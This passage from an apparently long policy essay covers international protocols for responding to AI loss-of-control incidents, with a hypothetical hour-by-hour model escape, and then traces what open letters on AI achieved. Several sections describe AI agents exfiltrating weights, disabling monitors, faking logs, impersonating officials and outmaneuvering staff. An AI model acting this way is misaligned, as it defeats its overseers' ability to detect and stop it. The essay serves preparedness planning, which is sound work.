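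The health regulations go further and are easier to update. Amendments bind every member state that does not object by a deadline, without ratification. The latest set took effect in September 2025 for 184 of the 197 parties, according to *Update from the World Health Organization*. The United States formally rejected it, and South Centre (2025), a policy organization of developing countries, reports that the few other refusals mostly concerned national sovereignty. An AI protocol would need a similar opt-out rule, because its technical definitions would go out of date within a year or two.

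Hotlines impose the lightest obligations. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis and used it dozens of times, according to the defense site War on the Rocks. Neither was required to use it, but each had a strong interest in hearing from the other.

### Deciding what counts and when to warn

A response protocol would start with a shared definition of an incident. Without one, a government might ignore a serious warning or mistake a routine fault for an attack. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes covering sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition would exclude gradual problems and trivial reports. It would probably also have excluded the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which injured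 nobody. A broader definition would catch such early signs, but it might produce so many reports that officials stop reading them.

A severity scale makes this choice less stark, because governments can exchange minor reports without treating them as emergencies. The nuclear industry's scale runs from 0 to 7, but it has a weakness, because people rate an accident by what they know so far. Japanese officials first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and a month later 7. For a fast-moving AI incident, responders should therefore also rate what could happen next and how sure they are of their assessment.

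The protocol would then need triggers, so that staff don't wait for certainty. The health regulations offer a useful model. Their *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* requires officials to report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu. For any other event, officials answer four questions, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must report it if at least two answers are yes. An AI protocol might always require a report when a model's weights leave the developer's control or a model disables the software that monitors it. For other events, officials could ask whether the system had reached outside computers and whether its owner could still turn it off.

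Any trigger will produce false alarms, and the rarer real escapes are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Suppose companies see 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which 10 are real escapes, and a detector catches nine of the 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless events. It will raise about 109 alarms, and only one in 12 will be real. Halting a system at every alarm makes sense only if a halt during a real escape prevents more than 12 times the damage that a halt causes. A brief pause in one test would easily meet that standard, but shutting down a country's data centers might not.

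Stock exchanges handle this by starting with a short pause. When the main American share index falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, whatever the cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow. He thinks companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty.

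Early forecasts can also help. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice calls for developers to estimate when they might build models beyond their highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan.

Deadlines are meant to prevent the silence that followed Chernobyl, but they matter less than when the clock starts. Under the health regulations, a country has 24 hours to notify the WHO after it finishes assessing an event, so a slow assessment delays the duty to notify. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* partly avoids this problem. British officials need the health ministry's approval to send a formal notice, but they may discuss a strongly suspected case with the WHO before laboratories confirm it. The nuclear convention also separates a bare first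 notice from fuller information later. An AI protocol could require a few facts within an hour or two of a trigger, before anyone knows the cause, and updates after that.

A country's first notice will sometimes be wrong, and other governments may punish the country anyway. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. If a country expected other governments to ban its AI models after an honest warning, it would have a reason to investigate quietly for another week before warning them. A protocol could discourage this delay by having members promise not to impose trade restrictions because of a first notice alone, though they might break that promise if their voters were frightened.

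### Ordering a halt and containing the system

Somebody must have the authority to stop the system, or responders may spend the most critical hours looking for a person who can decide. Developers can act fastest, but a halt would cost them money and embarrass them. A government has less of a conflict of interest, though it may not understand the alert. An international body could be neutral, but states have refused to give even the WHO the power to order measures.

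The WHO's record also shows how long a decision can take without that power. Its advisers were divided on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. By the time the WHO declared one on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818. Its caution was understandable, because critics had accused it of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. Today's rules, printed in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), give the WHO's head and the affected country 48 hours to agree on whether there is an emergency. If they don't agree, the WHO's head can consult an expert committee and decide without the country's consent.

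A workable compromise for AI might be to let the developer, its national regulator or the data center operator alone order a halt of perhaps 12 hours, and to require wider agreement to extend it. Someone would occasionally misuse this power, but a rival could not use it to keep a project shut down for months.

A halt at one site may not be enough if the system has left. Gruetzemacher lists the things an escaped system would need: data centers, networks and electricity, and eventually robots and factories. For a system that is deliberately resisting control, his plan escalates through three classes of response:

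| Class | Response to a system that resists control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular machines, other AI systems to counter it | Small if the diagnosis is right |
| 1 | Shutting down parts of the network, cutting off computing, coordinating with other countries | Large losses for businesses and public services |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and factories | Catastrophic harm, accepted only to prevent something worse |

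The early steps depend heavily on preparation. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send them out of the building in about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 44 hours, which gives staff time to notice. A test site with few users rarely needs the faster connection. Once the weights are outside, the developer's off-switch no longer helps, and responders must persuade the owners of other computers to act.

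Some of those owners will be abroad. Gruetzemacher says that responders would need either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A government that waits for permission gives the system more time. If it instead breaks into foreign computers to delete a copy, the other country may reasonably think it is under attack. A protocol could settle this in advance by naming who in each country will isolate a machine at another's request, and how quickly. States would still have to let foreign requests interrupt their own businesses.

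### Confirmation, public statements and restarting

Independent confirmation protects against mistakes and lies. A state could invent an incident to get a rival to shut down its data centers, and a company could blame hackers for something its own model did. The SETI principles handle doubt well because a second team with different instruments is unlikely to repeat the first team's error. Under the health regulations, if a country rejects the WHO's offer to help assess an event, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough.

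For AI, the second team would need logs and perhaps the model itself, which the owner will want to keep secret. Confirmation would also take time, so it should probably be required for escalating or prolonging a response, but not for starting one. The team must not rely on computers that the suspect system could have altered, which may be difficult if the system is good at hacking.

The protocol should also name in advance who will speak to the public and how their statements will be authenticated. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who would speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds". A system that could imitate voices and officials would make real statements much harder to recognize. Speaking early limits rumors, but it may show criminals which software flaws still work, and a system that can read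 the news would learn what the responders know. Under the health regulations, the WHO generally doesn't share a country's report with other countries until it has declared an emergency. That protects countries that report, but other countries whose computers might be affected next would want to know sooner.

Restarting too soon can undo the response, as it did at OpenAI in July. Gruetzemacher insists on eliminating the threat before relaxing containment, because an adversarial system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices. After an accident, disabling whatever allowed the agents to coordinate might be enough.

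It is difficult to decide what a protocol should do when nobody can prove a system either safe or dangerous. WHO recommendations expire after three months unless the WHO renews them, so those who want restrictions to continue must justify them. A protocol could do the reverse and keep the system off until independent testers clear it. That would be safer for a single model, since its owner could keep using an older one. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a nationwide network shutdown, because people would suffer every day it lasted.

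### Plans and exercises for AI

The most developed scheme for getting rival companies to stop together predates the incidents of 2026. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a procedure in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and withholds related research.
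3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

The pause could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Each option is harder to ignore than the last, but also harder to set up. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents supported a laboratory pausing over its own findings, but they might be less willing to stop their own work because of a competitor's test result.

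Pausing together would remove one reason to hide a bad result, since the company that reported it would not fall behind. But a company in the lead could avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, so Alaga and Schuett consider outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. They leave open how to define "similar" models and what score counts as failing. Governments might treat an agreement among competitors to stop work as a breach of antitrust law, though having an auditor or regulator relay the warning could reduce that risk. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their own incidents, but no agreement required either to stop when the other did.

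Coordinated pausing responds to a dangerous test result and assumes people still control the model. Other plans start after a model has escaped. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) included loss of control among three scenarios for which the US government should prepare, borrowing methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends protecting model weights and training methods better and building a safety culture at developers. Stronger security would help against both thieves and a model trying to copy itself to outside computers.

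Gruetzemacher's plan has the clearest instructions for containment, but it leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, where countries most need one another. A responder following it would know which shutdowns to consider but not how to convince a foreign government that they were necessary.

Exercises can reveal such gaps before a crisis does. RAND has been running a series called Day After AGI, in which participants act out a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. They must recommend a response to a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. This is a sensible test of how well American officials would cope with poor information and little time, but it can't show whether a Chinese official would believe a warning, because the participants play only one government. A joint US-Chinese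 exercise would be more informative, and both sides could avoid revealing secrets by using an invented company and model.

Some of this preparation needs no treaty. Chatham House suggests that existing organizations write their own procedures. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could do the same for incidents that cross borders. Both could keep contact lists up to date, though neither could order a data center to shut down.

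### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have publicly agreed that an incident channel should exist but have said almost nothing about how it would work. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one sentence about it from each government after the September summit.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts limited to AI incidents that threatened national security. Neither sentence contains that limit. The table compares the announcements with proposals by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, including Elmgren and Koh's design and a related one by Godek and Elmgren in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.

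| Part of the protocol | What the governments have announced | What the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The words "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" | Sudden events needing an urgent, large-scale response; shared categories to follow |
| Triggers and deadlines | None | Voluntary notices, with three tiers of use |
| Staffing | None | The US State Department and the government's AI testing center; China's foreign ministry and internet regulator |
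| Duties after a warning | None | No enforceable ones; consultation and a review afterward |
| Halting, containing, restarting | None | Outside the channel's purpose |

Staffing may decide whether the channel works. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the existing line between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during the 2023 dispute over a balloon that flew across the United States. Chinese leaders may have wanted to show displeasure, or nobody on duty may have had permission to speak, but the equipment was not the problem in those cases.

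Elmgren and Koh would therefore put the AI channel in civilian agencies, staff it with people who understand the technology, and have them exchange routine messages so that a call doesn't cause alarm. They would also bar accusations from the channel. That would help officials share facts about an accident, but in the first hours neither side may know whether it was an accident or an attack.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Military staff work all night, but routing AI warnings through them would tie the warnings to disputes over Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren think the countries can sustain a narrow dialogue when they meet regularly and both benefit. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea.

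A hotline between governments is worth having even without agreed rules for its use. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues for hotlines as a layer of defense for when prevention fails, and setting one up costs little. But if the governments never agree on when to use it, each official will have to decide during a crisis whether a warning would look responsible or weak. A short agreed list of events that always justify a call would leave officials much less to decide, without limiting what either country may build.

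### A hypothetical escape, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model in Oregon, the model begins copying itself to computers in China, and both governments have a full protocol in place. Each copy needs 16 chips and takes six hours to find and break into enough hardware for another (both numbers are invented).

| Hour | What happens | What people do under the protocol |
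|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model uses a stolen password to send its weights to rented chips in Guizhou, in southwestern China | Monitoring software flags the outgoing data |
| 1 | The first outside copy starts running | An engineer in Oregon stops the test and cuts the connection |
| 2 | The company confirms that the weights have left | It calls the American contact point, since this event is on the list |
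| 3 | Nobody knows the model's aim or whether other copies exist | American officials send China the time, the destination and ways to recognize the copy, marked as unconfirmed |
| 7 | The Guizhou copy starts a second one on servers in Virginia | Chinese officials are still checking the warning |
| 8 | | The Chinese cloud company isolates the first copy and saves its records |
| 9 | The records show traffic to Virginia | China warns the United States; both countries freeze suspicious rentals of chips for 12 hours |
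| 11 | Some hospitals and businesses lose services because of the freeze | Officials exempt the hospitals and issue a short joint statement |
| 12 | | The Virginia operator isolates the second copy, an hour before it could have made another |
| 24 | Searches find no more copies | Testers from outside the company compare the records from all three sites |
| 72 | The company asks to resume testing | Regulators refuse until it has replaced the stolen password, slowed the outgoing link and explained the escape |

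The protocol works here because people act before the copies multiply. If nobody intervened outside Oregon, there would be 16 copies at hour 25 and 256 at hour 49, about when the defense ministries could hold their first call. At hour 73 there would be 4,096, running on more than 65,000 chips. Growth would slow as the model ran out of poorly defended computers, but by then responders would be searching machines at many companies instead of two. With a legal reporting deadline of 72 hours, the first report would have come too late to contain the escape easily.

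The plan is most likely to fail at hour 3. To give China a useful warning, American officials must say where the copy is, which tells a rival where to find the weights of an unreleased American model. They might prefer to break into the Chinese servers and delete the copy themselves. If Chinese security staff noticed, they would see an American cyberattack and have good reason to disbelieve the warning that followed. This is a more urgent form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a warning detailed enough to be useful also gives away something valuable.

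Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that the receiving country will cut the power to the machines and let the other side watch the deletion by video. But a determined state could still secretly copy the model first. The American government would have to decide whether a stolen model was worse than an uncontrolled one, and it might not decide within an hour unless it had already considered the question.

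The case is also fairly easy for the responders. The model takes six hours per copy, doesn't hide well, and leaves accurate records. If the first copy had spread to ten countries with no contact points, or had waited quietly for a month before acting, the same staff following the same rules would probably have failed.

### Whether a protocol could stop something smarter than its responders

A pessimist can argue that a sufficiently capable system would read the protocol and use it to avoid detection. It would stay below the triggers, fake the logs that testers compare, and imitate the officials on the contact list. Or it might behave well until so many hospitals, banks and armies depended on it that nobody dared to turn it off. Any plan that relies on people noticing an escape and agreeing about it would then fail at the first step. Gruetzemacher partly accepts this. He separates cases in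 which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible", and offers no response plan for the second kind.

The optimistic answer is that every copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity, so a switch that physically cuts the power works however clever the software is. Gruetzemacher thinks engineers can use such limits to turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. For example, they could give power plants shutdown controls that only people can operate and require cryptographic authorization for robots. He adds that a system uncertain of winning may be less inclined to try. He also wants stronger food, medicine and power supplies, because leaders will hesitate to shut down infrastructure if they expect people to die as a result.

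These defenses have to be in place beforehand, and people can undermine them. A system that couldn't break a lock might persuade an employee to open it. Gruetzemacher cites a RAND analysis of three global options of last resort: AI tools built to hunt the escaped system, a shutdown of the internet, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. The shutdown would need the cooperation of nearly every government, and the pulse could destroy much of the electrical equipment that people need to survive.

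Both answers can be right about different systems. AI abilities are uneven. A model may be much better at hacking than the people responding to it but still depend on a few thousand chips in known buildings. OpenAI's agents outmaneuvered the company's staff for weeks in 2026, but stopped when the staff turned off the computers running them. A protocol would be most useful in cases like that, and such systems will probably appear before any that could defeat every response. But a protocol would be dangerous if companies or governments treated it as a reason to build a system they did not know how to control.

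## What each open letter on AI asked for and what followed

Most open letters on AI call for slowing or banning a technology before anyone needs an emergency plan for it. Seven letters published between July 2015 and July 2026 show how the requests have changed and who signed them.

| Letter | Request | Addressee | Signatories | Cost of signing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Governments | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, and many others | Low; few of them built weapons | Existing UN talks went on without a ban |
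| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | Over 30,000, few from leading laboratories | Low for most | No laboratory announced a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Very low | World leaders quoted it |
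| Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | Governments | Over 200 prominent people and 70 organizations | Low | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Nobody in particular | Over 100,000 | Low for most | No government adopted the ban |
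| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Human control, off-switches, company liability and a similar ban | Governments and companies | Politicians, campaigners and experts from left and right | Low | No national law adopted it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for setting the speed of AI development | The US government | Over 1,300 AI company employees by August | Moderate | The president rejected a slowdown |

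Before 2026, hardly anyone who signed a request for restraint would have had to stop their own work if the request had succeeded. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but it did not ask them to do anything.

### How to trace a letter's effects

A government that acts after an open letter may have acted for other reasons. Political scientists use process tracing to address this problem. They reconstruct the events linking a suspected cause to an outcome, and at each step they look for evidence that would be surprising if the cause had played no part. For an open letter, they would ask whether decision-makers cited it, whether they did what its signatories requested, and whether they would have done the same without it.

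A letter cannot have caused an event that came before it. Minutes in which a minister says a letter changed her mind would nearly prove its influence, but few such minutes become public, so their absence proves little. Public citations of a letter are weaker evidence than they look, because politicians like to quote scientists in support of decisions they have already made.

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a letter contributed to a law, and then learns that the law's sponsor cited it in a speech. If sponsors cite a letter 80% of the time when it mattered and 40% of the time when it didn't, the chance rises only to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. A leaked memo naming the letter as the reason would be much rarer, turning up perhaps 20% of the time if the letter mattered and 1% if it didn't. It would raise the chance to 83%. (All these percentages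 are invented.)

### Weapons talks that were older than the letter

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed it. Governments had agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons and had already met twice, so the letter cannot have started the talks. It may have helped keep them going, because campaigners could now show that many AI researchers opposed the weapons. In December 2016, governments decided to set up a formal group of experts.

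In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies published a second letter on the day that group was due to meet for the first time. The UN had cancelled the meeting because some countries hadn't paid their dues. The group met that November, after the money had been found, which suggests that funding mattered more than the letter.

### The pause letter of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its other requests, which got less attention, included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

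Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, along with a few DeepMind researchers. Pranksters added the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute removed them.

Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models said the letter added to hype about imaginary minds and distracted from the people AI was already hurting. LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate products but not research.

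No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have done part of what the letter asked, though nobody outside the company could check, and Altman did not present it as a concession. In November he told the *Financial Times* that work on GPT-5 had begun. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic was showing investors a plan for a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and it released Claude 2 in July.

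Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter came out. He bought thousands of chips that spring, announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not break the letter's terms, but he had joined the race he had asked others to suspend. He later said he had expected the letter to be futile. His case shows that the leaders had reason to be suspicious, since a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given everyone behind OpenAI six months to catch up.

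Officials did more with the letter than the laboratories did:

| Event in 2023 | Did officials cite the letter? | Did it match a request? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, 31 March | No | No | Yes; the regulator was enforcing privacy law |
| Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit, 17 April | Yes | Only loosely | Perhaps, but probably later |
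| Britain sets aside £100 million for an AI taskforce, 24 April | Not known | Partly; the letter wanted public money for safety | Probably |
| The European Parliament backs rules for general-purpose models, June | Its lead negotiators had, in April | Partly | Probably |
| President Biden orders companies to report very large training runs, October | No | Partly; the letter wanted large clusters tracked | Probably |

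The Italian decision came within days of the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused it. The strongest case for the letter's influence is the response in the European Parliament. Twelve lawmakers, including the two leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. But EU governments had already proposed some rules for such systems in 2022, and ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid. The letter probably hurried the lawmakers and gave them something to cite, but it is much less clear whether it changed any clause of the Act.

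In Washington, senators mostly cited the letter to disagree with it. At a hearing that May, Josh Hawley asked witnesses about a six-month moratorium, and Richard Blumenthal, the chair, answered that the rest of the world would not pause. Biden's order had many sources besides the letter. One of his aides told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain.

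Amodei, who signed the 2026 letter, still thinks the 2023 one was a mistake. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection if the time could only have been used for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the letter's other requests. Governments could have used six months to start hiring inspectors and counting chips, which were far fewer in 2023.

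### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The one-sentence statement was easy for politicians to cite. UN Secretary-General António Guterres referred to it within two weeks, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Few open letters are cited so clearly by someone with so much power. Her speech met the statement's request, which was only for attention.

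The cause of Britain's decision to hold the Bletchley summit is harder to trace. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but he had already discussed extreme risks with the heads of the same three companies at a meeting on 24 May. They may have persuaded him in person, in which case the statement mainly helped him explain the summit to everyone else.

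### Deadlines and prohibitions

The letters of 2025 again made specific requests. The Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025 as world leaders gathered at the UN, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors that no AI system should be allowed, and on how to enforce those limits. Two days later, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and no such agreement exists. Amodei has proposed to the Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would be one red line, but the ban has not been adopted.

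Unlike the extinction statement, this letter set a deadline, so anyone can check on 1 January 2027 whether governments did what the signatories asked.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence was signed by people who rarely sign the same letter, including Hinton, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 had a similar coalition and a longer program. The range of signatories suggests that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines in the United States, but few of them worked at the companies that would have to stop developing it.

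### Pacing the Frontier

The letter of 28 July 2026 came from inside those companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter expresses hope that AI could make the future dramatically better. But it says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It argues that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

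The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop, while the 2026 letter asked governments to create a way to slow AI development and leave the decision to use it for later. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this the 2026 letter's cleverest feature, because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. It also let people sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow down. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

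#### Who signed

The list had 1,134 names on the first evening. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of that list, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a vice president for safety at Google DeepMind. Hardly anyone from Musk's AI company signed.

Andrew Trask divided slightly later counts by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company, and thezvi reprinted the results:

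| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. The Google signatories include people from other parts of the company, so DeepMind's share is probably lower. The employee counts include sales staff and recruiters, so the share among researchers is probably higher at every company. A large majority at each company did not sign, and they may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy.

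Signing was less risky than it might have been, and less of a stand against employers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, Axios reported. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Many employees also own shares that could lose value if governments ever used the tools, so they have more to lose financially than a professor who signs.

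#### Complaints that it was too weak, and too strong

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, was grateful that the letter existed but went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He compared its opening line to bridge engineers who knew their bridge might collapse but began a joint warning by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could constrain machines that improve themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi prefers Soares's wording but thinks the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away. Both are probably right.

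Opponents on the other side saw the letter as the start of an international tyranny, or as a business strategy. Some of the suspicion was about who would control the pace of development. Responding to Amodei's later essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The letter is less open to this objection because it asks for government involvement, though the companies would presumably have a large say in the design.

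A plainer weakness is that the letter doesn't specify the tools, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted. This vagueness made the letter easier to sign but also easier for Washington to ignore.

### Washington's answer so far

Trump has not done what the letter asked. When a reporter asked him about Amodei's September call for a slowdown, he blamed warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*, 2026).

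On 29 September Trump gathered industry leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Outside evaluators could check that companies keep to a set pace of development, but the accord does not set one.

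The incident channel with China that the two governments announced that month is also a kind of governance tool, but it would carry warnings. The signatories wanted a way to control how fast AI develops.

Congress has been more receptive but has achieved no more. Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter by name a week after it appeared. In mid-September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may change that. Some lawmakers are discussing a special Senate committee on AI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026).

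### The letter and the breach

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face on 21 July, a week before the letter came out. Anything that happened in August could be a response to either or both.

The letter was probably not a response to the breach. It never mentions the breach, and more than a thousand people at rival companies would have been hard to organize in seven days. The letter is about automated research, which Anthropic had raised in June when it called for a way to coordinate a pause. The word "pace" may also come from Anthropic's June research, which the company says pointed to the need for tools to "deliberately pace" development. The breach may well have brought in extra signatures and much of the press coverage.

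Washington's turn toward safety testing began before both. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a month after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. An executive order followed on 2 June, with a voluntary review framework that the government did not publish. Another open letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump to release it. The testing policy cannot be credited to the July letter, because the policy came first.

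The best evidence of what prompted later events is the reasons people gave. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the congressman first discusses models that escaped and hacked real organizations, then the letter. In September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), cites the incidents but doesn't name the letter, although it also uses the phrase about pacing the frontier. The incidents may have made the issue urgent for the legislators, and they may have borrowed the phrase from the letter.

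Amodei links to the letter in his September essay to explain what he means by pacing, but gives two other reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In January he had already said he would favor slowing down if everyone did, so the letter is very unlikely to have persuaded him of this. It may have made speaking easier, since he knew how many of his own and his competitors' employees agreed.

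The letter's clearest effect was on the work of policy researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, quote its request in their first sentence and say they spent most of a week turning it into proposals for American regulation. They answer the objection about China by arguing that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal, a point Bessent and others rarely address. Nobody has adopted the proposals, but the researchers would probably not have written the document that week without the letter.

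### Effects on speed

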